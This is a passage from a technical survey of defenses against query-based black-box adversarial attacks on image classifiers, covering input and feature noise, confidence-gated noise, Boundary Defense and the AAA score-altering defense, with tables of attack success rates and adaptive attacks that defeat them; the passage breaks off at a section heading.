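On CIFAR-10, noise of 0.02 raised the attack's failure rate by six points, no more than the difference between the two runs on the undefended network. Noise of 0.05 raised it by 24 points, a clear gain, but lowered clean accuracy by 13 points. At 0.1 the model got most ordinary images wrong, and the attack seemed to succeed more often because many images needed no attack. Mild cropping gave no protection on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 it doubled the failure rate and lowered accuracy by seven points. Each test used only 100 images, so differences of five to ten points could be due to chance.

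The ImageNet rows are little evidence about the effect of noise, because PopSkipJump failed on 97 of 100 images even without a defense. SurFree, a label-only attack that uses the geometry of the boundary instead of estimating its direction, succeeded on 39 of 100 images against the same undefended network with the same budgets. PopSkipJump did slightly better with noise of 0.05 than without it. Zimmer and colleagues suggest that noise flips the label more easily when there are 1,000 classes, which helps an attacker who will accept any wrong answer.

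These results are compatible with the 2021 paper. An attacker who can send a million queries finds the boundary despite the noise, while one limited to 20,000 often runs out of queries before finding it. Noise of 0.02 lowers accuracy by a point or two, but the clear gain in protection was on CIFAR-100, where the attack still succeeded on 74 of 100 images. Noise of 0.05 protected better but lowered accuracy by 13 or 14 points on both CIFAR sets.

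Attackers may also have better tools than PopSkipJump by now. *Certifiable Black-Box Attacks with Randomized Adversarial Examples* (2023) proposes an attack that sends randomly generated inputs and has a provable probability of success. The attack targets both randomized defenses and services that look for suspiciously similar queries, such as thousands of near-copies of one picture.

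## Adding noise only near the decision boundary or inside the network

Adding noise to every input lowers accuracy for every customer, but attackers need precise answers mainly near the decision boundary. A label-only attack spends nearly all its queries there, and a score-based attack has to cross the boundary at the end. Most ordinary images lie away from the boundary and get high confidence scores, so a provider could add strong noise near it and leave the other answers exact. A provider could also add noise inside the network, at a layer where it disrupts attackers more than customers.

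### Random answers near a watermark threshold

The idea of randomizing only the answers near the decision boundary is older than adversarial examples. A digital watermark is a faint secret pattern that an owner adds to an image. A detector measures how strongly an image correlates with the pattern and answers "marked" if the correlation exceeds a threshold. An attacker who can query the detector can alter a marked image until its correlation is right at the threshold, then change one pixel at a time. Each change that flips the answer reveals a little of the pattern, until the attacker knows enough to remove it. To prevent this, Linnartz and van Dijk proposed in 1998 that the detector answer at random near the threshold.

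Random answers near the decision boundary make the attack much slower, but it still works. Suppose the chance of the answer "marked" rises linearly from 0 to 1 across a band of correlations. If changing one pixel moves the correlation by a hundredth of the band's width, the chance changes by one percentage point. To detect this, an attacker can query the images with and without the change $M$ times each and compare their shares of "marked" answers. Near the middle of the band, the difference between the shares has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.5/M}$. Reducing that to one percentage point takes 5,000 queries per image, and a band twice as wide takes four times as many.

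The owner of the watermark loses little, because marked images normally lie far above the threshold and unmarked ones far below it. In 2018, Quiring, Arp and Rieck pointed out that a query attack on a classifier closely resembles an attack on a watermark detector, so a defense for one may suit the other. Ordinary inputs are a harder problem for classifiers, because customers' photographs aren't designed to lie far from the boundary.

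### Boundary Defense

Aithal and Li (2022), in *Boundary Defense Against Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, use the top confidence score to recognize queries near the boundary. If $p(x)$ is the list of confidence scores for an image, the service returns

$$\tilde p(x)=\begin{cases}p(x) & \text{if } \max_k p_k(x)>\theta\\ p(x)+V,\quad V\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The service adds a separate random number to each class's confidence score, with new numbers for each query. It then clips the scores to between 0 and 1, or returns only the class with the highest noisy score. For ImageNet, Aithal and Li recommend $\theta=0.3$ and $\sigma=0.1$. This $\sigma$ is large because the noise is added to confidence scores, which the paper calls "softmax logits". On the full validation set of 50,000 images, these settings lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 1.5 points, depending on the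 network.

The paper reports that these settings reduce attack success "to almost 0", but that figure comes from targeted attacks. The results for untargeted attacks, in the supplement, are weaker. The next table shows the success rates on 100 ImageNet images with noise of 0.1.

| Attack | Attacker's goal | No defense | $\theta=0.3$ | $\theta=0.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | one chosen class | 100% | 8% | not given |
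| SimBA | one chosen class | 96.5% | 2% | not given |
| HopSkipJump (labels only) | one chosen class | 100% | 0% | not given |
| AutoZOOM (gradient estimate) | any wrong class | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Square Attack | any wrong class | 100% | 38% | 30% |
| SimBA | any wrong class | 100% | 96% | 0% |

Raising the threshold to 0.4 reduced accuracy by 2.0 points. At 0.6, the reduction was 3.5 points, and Square Attack still succeeded on 15% of images.

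The difference between the two goals probably comes from how high the top score is at the boundary. The two leading classes have equal scores there, so neither can exceed 0.5, but both can come close. If an image changes from "cat" to "fox" with hardly any probability on other classes, the top score never falls much below 0.5, and a defense with a threshold of 0.3 or 0.4 adds no noise. In the invented example from the first section, the top score never fell below 0.47. Zimmer and colleagues show a real binary search between a cat and a bird in which the model gave the cat 0.440 and the bird 0.441 next to the boundary.

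Targeted attacks on ImageNet more often pass through images that don't clearly resemble any class. Even a threshold of 0.1 completely stopped two of the four score-based targeted attacks, so those attacks must have passed through images where every class had a probability below 10%.

Aithal and Li also justify the threshold by calculating that a model with 1,000 classes is almost never right when the true class scores below 0.32, so noise there should not reduce accuracy. Their calculation is inconsistent because they first assume that no wrong class scores above $(1-s)/999$, where $s$ is the true class's score, and then assign one wrong class all the leftover probability, which is about $(1-s)/2$. At $s=0.3$, the assumed maximum is 0.0007 and the leftover is 0.35. A calibrated model is right on about a quarter of the images to which it gives a top score of 0.25, and noise can make those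 answers wrong. The measured loss of accuracy is therefore better evidence than the formula.

Aithal and Li tested informed attackers by raising the query limit from ten thousand to ten billion and varying the step size. Neither change helped the attacks much. But at a thousand images a second, ten billion queries would take almost four months for one picture, so the attacks must have stopped on their own long before reaching the limit. Aithal and Li did not try averaging repeated queries, the obvious response to noise that a service adds after the model has run. With noise of 0.1 on each score, telling apart two margins that differ by 0.02 takes about 100 repeats of each image, and a difference of 0.002 takes about 10,000. Averaging would therefore take many queries, but only for the part of the attack that happens below the threshold.

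### What the 2026 retest measured

Dashtbani and colleagues published much worse results under the name Boundary Defense. In their test on ResNet-50, Square Attack succeeded on 87.8% of ImageNet images, compared with the 38% Aithal and Li had reported for the same attack.

Part of the gap comes from different limits on the attacker's changes. The 87.8% is for an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.05, while Aithal and Li measured changes with the $\ell_2$ norm. When Dashtbani and colleagues used an $\ell_2$ budget of 5, the success rate was 38.8%, almost exactly the original figure. The match is partly a coincidence, because Aithal and Li set a separate $\ell_2$ limit for each attack, at several times the smallest value that let nearly every attempt succeed without the defense.

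The two papers also seem to have tested different defenses. Dashtbani and colleagues describe theirs as random noise on the logits and give the setting only as "$c=1$", with no confidence threshold. They also measured how much it changed the scores of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, and the smallest change was 0.0000075. A working threshold would have left many confident images unchanged, and noise of 0.1 on the ten confidence scores would have changed every image's scores by far more than that. The measurements fit noise added to the raw logits of every image, before the conversion to confidence scores. If the ImageNet test used the same code, the 87.8% result shows that uniform logit noise is weak but is little evidence about Boundary Defense as published.

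In the retest on CIFAR-10, sending each query ten times and averaging the responses raised Square Attack's success against this logit noise from 56.5% to 69.9%. In a separate run with 50 repeats, it reached 88.9%. Averaging should also remove most of the noise that Boundary Defense adds below its threshold.

### A gate for any randomized defense

Zimmer and colleagues start from a poor bargain. On CIFAR-10, input noise of 0.07 raised PopSkipJump's failure rate from 47% to 60% and lowered clean accuracy from 95% to 65%. Their method keeps the noise but applies it only to uncertain images. For any defense $D$ that needs no retraining, such as input noise, random cropping or JPEG compression, the service uses

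$$F(x)=\begin{cases}f_D(x) & \text{if } \max_k f_k(x)<\tau\\ f(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $f$ is the ordinary model, $f_D$ is the same model with the defense applied, and $\tau$ is the threshold. At $\tau=0$ the defense never runs, and at $\tau=1$ it always does. The service runs the model once to get the confidence, and a second time if the confidence is below the threshold. Neural networks tend to be overconfident, so Zimmer and colleagues first calibrate the model by dividing all its logits by one constant, chosen so that the confidence scores match the actual share of correct answers as closely as possible.

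The table shows results for input noise of 0.05 at different thresholds. "Failed" is the share of 100 images that PopSkipJump could not break within 20,000 queries.

| Threshold $\tau$ | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 failed | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (never, two runs) | 95% | 47% and 41% | 60% | 15% and 17% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 44% | 58% | 23% |
| 0.7 | 94% | 47% | 55% | 31% |
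| 0.8 | 94% | 59% | 53% | 38% |
| 0.97 | 87% | 64% | 48% | 38% |
| 1 (always) | 82% | 71% | 46% | 46% |

At a threshold of 0.8, CIFAR-10 accuracy fell by one point, and the attack failed on 59% of images, almost as many as with noise of 0.07 on every input. A threshold of 0.5 gave no protection on CIFAR-10, although every point on the boundary has a top score of at most 0.5. The noisy band is probably too thin at that setting, and nearby queries on either side still get exact answers.

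The threshold of 0.8 lowered accuracy by seven points on CIFAR-100 and one point on CIFAR-10 because the CIFAR-100 model is unsure more often. A calibrated model with 60% accuracy has an average confidence of about 0.6, so at least a quarter of its images must score below 0.8. The CIFAR-10 model has an average confidence of about 0.95, so at most a quarter of its images can score below 0.8.

The gains are less certain than they appear in the table. A difference between two failure rates has a standard error of about seven points, and the best settings come from a grid of dozens of combinations, some of which will look good by chance. On CIFAR-10, the gain at 0.8 is 12 to 18 points over the undefended runs, or around two standard errors.

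Zimmer and colleagues also tested JPEG compression, which discards fine detail in a fixed way, against the label-only attack SurFree. On ImageNet, compressing only images with confidence below 0.3 raised the attack's failure rate from 61% to 82% and lowered accuracy from 81% to 80%. Compressing every image was worse on both measures, with a 72% failure rate and 76% accuracy. On CIFAR-100, at one compression setting, the failure rate went from 90% to 51% to 94% as the threshold rose from 0.7 to 0.8 to 0.9. Because the results vary so much, any single figure for JPEG compression against SurFree is hard to trust.

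Adversarial training protects far better than the best gated defense against PopSkipJump, but worse against SurFree. With model accuracy at 91% on CIFAR-10, PopSkipJump failed on 83% of images against an adversarially trained model and on 43% against the gated defense. SurFree failed on 76% and 84%, respectively.

A gate also gives attackers a threshold to find. If a service returns scores, the attacker can use exact answers until the top score drops to the threshold, so only the last part of the attack faces noise. An attacker can also find the threshold from labels. If identical queries return different labels, the image's top score must be below the threshold, so the attacker can search for the edge of the noisy region, which it reaches before the decision boundary. Finding that edge takes repeated queries, and the noise must be strong enough to flip labels there. Neither Aithal and Li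 nor Zimmer and colleagues tested an attack designed around the gate.

### Noise inside the network

*Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*, by Nguyen, Lao and colleagues, adds noise to every query but moves it into the model. Split the network into a first part $h$, which turns the image into features, and a second part $g$, which turns the features into scores. The service returns

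$$g\bigl(h(x)+\delta\bigr),\qquad \delta\sim\mathcal N(0,\nu^2 I),$$

with fresh noise for each query. Input noise is the special case in which $h$ does nothing.

Their main theorem gives the chance that noise reverses the attacker's keep-or-discard decision in a random search. On a straight slope, with a random step of size $\mu$, it is

$$P(\text{wrong sign})\approx\frac1\pi\arctan\!\left(\sqrt2\,\frac{\nu}{\mu}\cdot\frac{\|\nabla_h m\|}{\|\nabla_x m\|}\right).$$

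The paper writes the noise sizes as variances, while this version uses standard deviations. The last fraction is how steeply the margin $m$ changes with the features relative to how steeply it changes with the image. For input noise the fraction is 1, which gives the formula used for the table of wrong decisions in the section on input noise. If the fraction is 2, noise half as large as the input noise misleads the attacker equally often.

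This does not mean that the provider should pick the layer with the largest fraction, because noise there also disturbs ordinary answers more. On the same straight-slope assumption, an image that the model classifies correctly keeps its label with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{m(x)}{\nu\,\|\nabla_h m(x)\|}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A good layer is one where images close to the boundary have small gradients, so that they keep their labels, and images far from the boundary have large ones, so that the noise hides the attacker's progress.

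Nguyen and colleagues measured these quantities on several networks and concluded that adding noise to deeper layers works better. On a vision transformer with CIFAR-10, noise in layer 1 left 67.5% accuracy after 1,000 queries of Square Attack, and noise in layer 11 left 78.0%, with about the same loss of clean accuracy. On VGG-19, accuracy rose from 41.0% with noise in layer 1 to 68.9% with noise in layer 8, then fell to 55.9% with noise in layer 15. They also found that the fraction in the formula grew on VGG-19 as an image moved towards the boundary, so the noise misleads an attacker more as the attack proceeds. The fraction hardly grew on ResNet-50 and DeiT, another transformer.

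In their main tests, they added the noise near the end of the network. The next table shows the accuracy left after Square Attack made up to 10,000 queries with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.05. Both defenses used settings that lowered clean accuracy by about two points (between 1.4 and 3.0).

| Images | Network | Input noise | Feature noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 39.8% | 41.5% |
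| | VGG-19 | 17.8% | 22.2% |
| | DeiT | 66.0% | 69.0% |
| | ViT | 60.9% | 62.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 48.8% | 52.8% |
| | VGG-19 | 27.1% | 58.4% |
| | DeiT | 67.6% | 67.9% |
| | ViT | 61.2% | 62.7% |

Feature noise did better than input noise in every row, but the gap exceeded five points only for VGG-19 on CIFAR-10. Against NES on ImageNet, input noise did slightly better on three of the four networks. Neither stopped RayS, a label-only attack that searches for the direction of the nearest decision boundary. On CIFAR-10, RayS reduced ResNet-50's accuracy to 14.4% with feature noise and 12.0% with input noise, after clean accuracy had already fallen by four to six points.

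Averaging repeated queries works well against noise placed this late. If only the final linear layer follows the noise, the random error in each logit averages to zero. An attacker who averages the logarithms of the returned scores therefore approaches the original differences between logits, whereas input noise leaves some error after averaging. On VGG-19 with CIFAR-10, a Square Attack limited to 10,000 total queries left 58.4% accuracy without repeats and 23.1% with ten repeats of each query. Input noise did worse, with accuracy falling from 27.1% to 3.2%.

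Late noise probably swaps similar classes less often than separate noise on each logit does. Feature noise $\delta$ changes the difference between the logits of classes $y$ and $k$ by $(w_y-w_k)\cdot\delta$, where $w_y$ and $w_k$ are the classes' weights in the final layer. Two breeds of dog probably have similar weights, so the noise shifts both logits by similar amounts and rarely changes their order. Independent noise swaps them as easily as any other pair. This may be why Dashtbani and colleagues lost only 0.2 points of ImageNet accuracy with noise on the features and 2.2 with noise on the logits.

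### One lucky answer

Feature noise also looked weaker in the 2026 retest. Dashtbani and colleagues ran Square Attack on ResNet-50 with the same $\ell_\infty$ budget and query limit as the original tests, and it succeeded on 77.5% of ImageNet images. The original results imply a success rate between 47% and 64%, depending on the noise level and on whether the remaining accuracy counts images that the model misclassified before the attack. The retest probably used weaker noise, since it lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points, compared with 0.7 and 1.9 in the original. With an $\ell_2$ budget of 5, the retest reversed the original ranking of feature noise and input noise. The attack succeeded on 68.4% of images against feature noise and 27.8% against input noise of 0.02.

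Measured protection also depends on how attack success is counted. In their main tests, Nguyen and colleagues checked each candidate image with nine more queries and required most of the answers to be wrong. In an appendix, they counted a single wrong answer as success. With this looser criterion, ViT's accuracy on ImageNet under Square Attack fell by about a quarter, from 60.2% to 44.8% with feature noise and from 58.1% to 44.0% with input noise. The lead of feature noise shrank from two points to less than one.

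The single-answer count is appropriate when an attacker can keep resubmitting an image. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that images near the boundary are vulnerable to this and suggest that a service could block repeated submissions of the same image, though an attacker could evade the block by submitting near-copies.

### Who pays for selective noise

When a gate adds noise only to images the model is uncertain about, the whole loss of accuracy is on those images, so the average over all images understates the effect on them. On CIFAR-10, a threshold of 0.8 lowered overall accuracy by about one point. At most a quarter of the images fell below the threshold, so accuracy on those images must have dropped by at least about four points.

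On ImageNet, Boundary Defense does much more damage to the answers for uncertain images. Suppose the model gives a photograph of a rare orchid a score of 0.25 for the correct class and spreads the rest thinly over the other 999. The service adds noise of 0.1 to all 1,000 scores. The largest noise value among the other 999 classes is usually about 0.32, so the orchid's score stays on top only about one time in four. Otherwise, the service returns an effectively random class. If a customer sends the photograph again, the answer will probably change.

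The noise also raises the top score returned for this photograph to about 0.34 on average, from a true value of 0.25. A customer who sends every image scoring below 0.3 to a person for checking would now accept most of these random answers automatically. With ten classes the problem almost disappears, because the largest of nine random numbers is much smaller and the top class usually leads by more. This fits Aithal and Li's finding that accuracy barely changed on handwritten digits and on their better CIFAR-10 model.

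Adding noise to every input also changes the labels of uncertain images most often, as the formula for keeping a label shows. If the noise typically moves the margin by 0.1, an image with a margin of 0.5 almost never changes its label, while one with a margin of 0.05 changes it 31% of the time. A gate with the same noise does no extra harm to the second image and spares customers whose images have margins in between. But the main advantage of a gate is that it lets the provider use stronger noise. Compared with mild noise on every input, a gate with strong noise improves the answers for easy images and worsens them for hard ones.

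Some customers will send many more images that fall below the threshold than others. Dashtbani and colleagues note that images unlike the training data typically get a smaller gap between the top two scores. A plant-identification service trained mostly on garden flowers would give exact answers to gardeners but random ones to a botanist working with rare species. Images from a customer's old camera might also fall below the threshold repeatedly. The papers on these defenses measure accuracy on standard test sets, which closely resemble the training images, so they probably understate the loss of accuracy for such customers. A provider could estimate this loss before deployment by measuring the share of each customer's ordinary queries that fall below the threshold.

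## Returning scores that lead the attacker the wrong way

An attacker can average away random noise, or at least most of it. Adversarial Attack on Attackers, or AAA, uses no randomness. The service runs the model as usual, keeps the predicted label, and changes the scores by a fixed rule, so that a step towards an adversarial example looks like a step away from one. The same image always gets the same answer, so repeating a query gains nothing. The defense appeared in 2022 at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, and Chen, in *AAA*, has published code that reruns its experiments. (This is a different Chen from the one behind HopSkipJump.)

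### The linear rule

AAA works on the margin between logits, which precise confidence scores also reveal. The linear version, AAA-linear, cuts the range of possible margins into intervals of length $t$ and reverses the order within each one. For a true margin $m$, the service shows

$$m_{\text{shown}} = 2\left\lfloor \frac{m}{t}\right\rfloor t + t - m,$$

where $\lfloor\cdot\rfloor$ rounds down to a whole number. Take $t=6$. A true margin of 5 gives $0+6-5=1$, and a true margin of 4 gives 2. The attacker has made progress, but the margin on display has risen from 1 to 2, so a search that keeps only changes that lower the margin throws the progress away.

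Suppose the logits for a photograph are 9 for cat, 4 for fox and 1 for dog. To show a margin of 1 between cat and fox, the service can lower the cat's logit to 5. The cat still leads, but its confidence score is 72% instead of 99.3%. The attacker then finds a change that moves the true logits to 8.5, 4.5 and 1. The cat's true score has dropped to 98.1%, but the service now shows a margin of 2, so the score the attacker sees rises to 88%.

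An attacker who follows these scores moves away from flipping the label. Starting from a true margin of 5, the search accepts changes that raise it towards 6, where the shown margin approaches zero, and then stalls. From there, it accepts only a change that takes the true margin from just under 6 to below zero in a single jump, which flips the label. The same happens one interval higher for images with larger margins. A longer interval requires a longer jump, but it also moves the scores further from their true values.

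### Why the designers added a sine version

An attacker who knows the linear rule can simply look for changes that raise the shown margin. There is an even more direct way, because the rule undoes itself. Applied to a shown margin of 1, it gives $6-1=5$, the true margin. Anyone who knows $t$ and receives exact scores could therefore calculate the true margin after every query. (In practice the recovered value would be approximate, because AAA also adjusts the scores for calibration.)

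AAA-sine was the designers' answer to searches in the reverse direction. The formula that Fu and colleagues give for it simplifies to

$$m_{\text{shown}} = m + \alpha t \sin\!\left(\frac{2\pi m}{t}\right),$$

with $t=6$ and $\alpha=0.7$ in their tests. The next table applies both rules to a falling true margin.

| True margin | Shown by AAA-linear | Shown by AAA-sine |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 11 | 10.6 |
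| 6 | 12 | 6.0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 5.6 |
| 1 | 5 | 4.6 |

Under AAA-sine, the returned margin falls with the true margin from 6 to about 4.3. As the true margin drops from 4.3 to 1.7, the returned margin rises, and below 1.7 it falls again. An attacker searching for lower returned margins gets stuck near a true margin of 4.3, and one searching for higher returned margins gets stuck near 1.7. The designers expected this to stop both kinds of search.

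The sine version protects less well against an ordinary attack. At a true margin of 4.3 the shown margin is about 0.2, and it doesn't go lower until the true margin is almost zero. Escaping therefore takes a jump of a little over 4, compared with 6 under the linear rule.

### Adjusting the logits

Changing the top logit alone would be enough to show any margin. AAA's designers instead search for a whole new list of logits $z'$, using 100 small optimization steps that reduce

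$$\bigl|m(z')-m_{\text{shown}}\bigr| + \beta\,\bigl|p(z')-p_T\bigr|.$$

The first term pulls the margin of the new list towards the misleading value. In the second, $p(z')$ is the new confidence score of the top class, and $p_T$ is the score that class would have if the service divided all the original logits by a constant $T$. This is temperature scaling, which Zimmer and colleagues also use to calibrate their model. The weight $\beta$ balances misleading attackers against giving customers sensible scores. Dashtbani and colleagues took their value, 5, from the published code.

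The adjustment starts from the finished logits, so the time it takes doesn't depend on the size of the network. On a WideResNet-28, which takes about 1 millisecond to process a CIFAR-10 image, the 100 steps added 0.15 milliseconds. Twenty steps gave nearly the same protection.

### The original experiments

The designers ran five score-based attacks on three networks, using all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and 1,000 ImageNet images. The $\ell_\infty$ perturbation budget was 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. The ImageNet budget is about a third of the 0.05 used in most of the later tests. The table shows how many images two of the networks still classified correctly after 2,500 queries per image. Images that a network misclassified before the attack count as failures.

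| Network | Measure | No defense | Input noise 0.02 | Adversarial training | AAA-linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28, CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | 94.8% | 91.1% | 87.0% | 94.8% |
| | Calibration error | 0.035 | 0.063 | 0.110 | 0.025 |
| | After Square Attack | 0.1% | 49.2% | 67.4% | 80.6% |
| | After SignHunter | 0.0% | 47.8% | 66.8% | 76.7% |
| | After Bandit | 41.0% | 41.7% | 76.3% | 78.4% |
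| WideResNet-50, ImageNet | Clean accuracy | 77.1% | 75.3% | 66.3% | 77.2% |
| | Calibration error | 0.054 | 0.058 | 0.050 | 0.043 |
| | After Square Attack | 9.3% | 50.5% | 51.1% | 62.5% |
| | After SignHunter | 13.9% | 53.0% | 56.2% | 56.8% |
| | After NES | 64.9% | 66.1% | 64.4% | 67.1% |

Square Attack broke about 15% of the CIFAR-10 images that the AAA-defended network had classified correctly, compared with nearly all of them without a defense. Nearly all the successes came in the first 100 queries, after which accuracy fell only from 81.4% to 80.6% by query 2,500, as one would expect if an attack either succeeds with its first large squares or stays stuck. AAA's advantage was smaller on ImageNet, and against SignHunter it only tied with adversarial training. The NES results are little evidence for any defense, because 2,500 queries weren't enough for NES to do much damage to the undefended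 network either.

AAA also did well when its designers varied the attack. Under a targeted attack on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by only about three points in 2,500 queries. Under Square Attack with an $\ell_2$ budget of 2.5, the network with AAA kept 63.5% accuracy, compared with 25.2% for an adversarially trained network. AAA did worst against QueryNet, which trains its own copies of the target model on the answers it receives and had help from a large supply of test images. QueryNet cut accuracy to 50.0% within 100 queries, while the undefended network kept almost no accuracy.

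### The claim about calibration

AAA-linear lowered the calibration error on all three networks by 12% to 30% of its original value. In 2026 Dashtbani and colleagues confirmed the effect for AAA-sine on a ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10, where the error fell from 0.027 to 0.022.

AAA's better calibration probably comes mostly from temperature scaling, which a provider can use without misleading anyone. Among the AAA settings tested, those that put more weight on misleading attackers tended to raise the calibration error. A fairer test would compare AAA with the same network after temperature scaling alone.

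Scores for single photographs can also be far off even when the average error is low. Under the linear rule, a photograph with a true margin of 5.5, about which the model is almost certain, has a target margin of 0.5, which limits its top score to 62% however the service sets the other logits. A doubtful photograph with a true margin of 0.5 has a target margin of 5.5, which with ten classes means a top score of at least 96%. The calibration term reduces both errors, but removing them entirely would also remove the misleading margin.

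This would most affect customers who send uncertain cases to a person. Among photographs with true margins between 0 and 6, the linear rule gives the most doubtful ones the highest shown margins. Photographs with a true margin above 6 keep a shown margin of at least 6, so their scores hardly change. These are probably the majority on CIFAR-10, which would explain how the average can improve while the order of the doubtful cases gets worse. The sine version reverses the order only in the middle 43% of each interval.

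### Reversing direction when progress stalls

The designers tested two adaptive versions of Square Attack, one that searched in both directions and one that searched only for higher returned margins. Chen's repository has a command for each. The table shows the CIFAR-10 network's remaining accuracy after 100 queries per image.

| Attack | No defense | AAA-linear | AAA-sine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Square Attack | 39.4% | 81.4% | 78.3% |
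| Both directions | 57.1% | 62.9% | 76.7% |
| Opposite direction only | 94.8% | 57.3% | 76.4% |

The results support the switch to the sine version, but 100 queries is very few, because an attacker has to get stuck, notice it and search another way, possibly several times, before reaching the decision boundary. The two teams that returned to AAA in 2026 gave their attackers 2,500 and 10,000 queries.

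Both teams had the same idea. Fu and colleagues changed Square Attack as follows.

1. Search as usual, keeping changes that lower the shown margin.
2. After 23 proposals in a row without an improvement, switch to keeping changes that raise it.
3. After another 23 failures in a row, switch back, and continue until the label changes or the queries run out.

They picked 23 by experiment because it helped the attacker most. The next table shows the share of 1,000 ImageNet images still classified correctly after 2,500 queries with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.05. All were classified correctly before the attack.

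| Network | Attack | No defense | AAA-linear | AAA-sine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-50 | Ordinary | 1.6% | 73.4% | 52.4% |
| | Reversing | 5.9% | 22.2% | 36.8% |
| RegNet-Y | Ordinary | 3.1% | 79.9% | 61.7% |
| | Reversing | 6.9% | 17.5% | 41.5% |
| MaxViT-T | Ordinary | 15.1% | 91.9% | 70.5% |
| | Reversing | 39.1% | 40.6% | 56.3% |

The linear version, which protected best against the ordinary attack, lost 51 to 62 points, while the sine version lost 14 to 20. With an $\ell_2$ budget of 10 and 1,500 queries, the sine version lost 15 to 20 points. Fu and colleagues ran each test once, but differences this large on three networks are unlikely to be due to chance.

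Accepting some bad steps was not enough to beat the sine version. The variant of Square Attack that sometimes keeps a worse image left WideResNet-50 with 55.9% accuracy, more than the ordinary attack did. To escape, the attacker has to move against the returned scores deliberately and for long enough.

Dashtbani and colleagues call their version the Pendulum attack, which switches direction after a set number of failures in a row. They tested it against AAA-sine with a ResNet-18, 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, a budget of 0.05 and up to 10,000 queries.

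| Attack | Success rate | Average queries per success |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Square Attack | 45.8% | 115 |
| Pendulum, switching after 5 failures | 74.9% | 2,370 |
| Pendulum, switching after 10 failures | 81.4% | 2,946 |

In a separate run, the ordinary attack succeeded on 44.0% of images with 1,000 queries and 46.2% with 10,000, so more queries alone would have helped it little. Dashtbani and colleagues used an interval of 4 instead of 6, which makes the jump shorter and may explain part of AAA-sine's weakness in their test.

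AAA's designers had argued that adaptive attacks are hard in practice, because an outsider must use queries to find out which defense a service has. The reversing attack doesn't need to know, since the only signal it uses is getting stuck. It also does nearly as well as the ordinary attack on some undefended models, leaving about four points more accuracy on WideResNet-50 and RegNet-Y. An attacker could therefore use it against every service by default, although it left 24 points more accuracy on an undefended MaxViT-T.

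### Why a fixed, smooth rule can be reversed

The rule is deterministic, so an image always gets the same scores, and an attacker comparing two images knows that any difference isn't random noise. The rule is also smooth within each stretch of margins, so a small step nearly always stays on a stretch where the shown margin moves consistently with the true one or consistently against it. On each stretch, either lowering or raising the shown margin therefore makes real progress. The attacker doesn't know which, but can try one and switch when the attack stalls.

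Against the sine version with $t=6$, an attacker starting from an image with a true margin of 6 would first accept changes that lower the shown margin, which bottoms out when the true margin reaches 4.3. The attacker would then switch to accepting changes that raise the shown margin, and the true margin can fall from 4.3 to 1.7 while the shown one climbs from 0.2 to 5.8. After the attacker switches back, both margins would fall together until the label changes.

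The second stage can also go wrong. At the bottom of the dip, the shown margin rises on both sides, so a change that raises the true margin from 4.3 to 5 also looks like success. An attacker who climbs out on the wrong side ends up further from the boundary and has to come back. This probably explains why the Pendulum attack needed thousands of queries and still failed on about a fifth of the images. An attacker who knows the interval might avoid some of these detours. With $t=6$, a shown margin above 6 always means a true margin above 6, so the attacker could notice the mistake and return to an earlier image. Neither team tried this.

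The linear rule has no dips inside an interval, but the shown margin drops sharply at each edge. An attacker who only searches for higher shown margins can bring an image from a true margin of 8 down to 6, where the shown margin reaches 12. Another small step, to 5.9, would drop the shown margin to 0.1, so the search stops there. An attacker who switches direction accepts that step and can then search upwards again until the image reaches the boundary.

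Fu and colleagues conclude that any continuous and smooth rule has this weakness, because every rising or falling stretch gives the attacker a reliable direction. They instead break the curve into short pieces, and Dashtbani and colleagues instead bring back randomness.

### The protection that remains

In the CIFAR-10 test, AAA-sine still increased the number of queries the attack needed. Square Attack needed an average of 115 queries against the undefended ResNet-18 and succeeded on every image. Against AAA-sine, the Pendulum attack needed an average of 2,946, about 26 times as many, and failed on 19% of images. If each failure counts as 10,000 queries, the average rises to about 4,260, or 37 times the undefended figure. At Clarifai's 2018 price, 115 queries cost 28 cents and 2,946 cost about $7.

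On ImageNet, the sine version, which leaves every label unchanged, kept 35 to 41 points more accuracy than an undefended network when each faced its most effective attack. Input noise did better in the same tests, with at least 46% of images surviving on every network, but Fu and colleagues did not test it against averaging.

AAA's worst case also depends on attacks that ignore the scores. Its designers considered label-only attacks too inefficient to matter and supported this by running one, RamBo, on the undefended CIFAR-10 network. With an $\ell_2$ budget of 1.5, 2,500 queries left accuracy almost unchanged at 94.1%, but at a budget of 2.5 accuracy fell to 10.4%. Because AAA returns the same labels as the undefended model, RamBo would do about the same damage to the defended one. The 63.5% accuracy that AAA kept under Square Attack at that budget therefore considerably overstates its protection.

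RamBo may also be a poor guide to how well label-only attacks work with fewer queries. HopSkipJump brought about 70% of its CIFAR-10 examples within 8/255 of the original with 1,000 queries and only labels. That is fewer queries than the Pendulum attack needed on average, and a smaller change to the image, though on a different network. If the comparison holds, an informed attacker would do better to ignore AAA's scores, and the service is about as hard to attack as one that returns only labels. Customers would still have the advantage of getting scores, but those scores would be least trustworthy for images on which the model is unsure.

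## Three score-altering defenses published in 2026

*Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (AAA; Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2022) alters scores with a smooth rule, which an attacker can follow to the decision boundary by reversing direction whenever progress stalls. Three defenses from 2026 try to prevent this. Dashed Line Defense cuts the rule into short pieces, Random Logit Scaling multiplies the logits by a random number, and Gradient Confusion Defense uses the model's own gradients to choose misleading scores. All three change the scores after the model has run and keep the predicted label.

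### Dashed Line Defense

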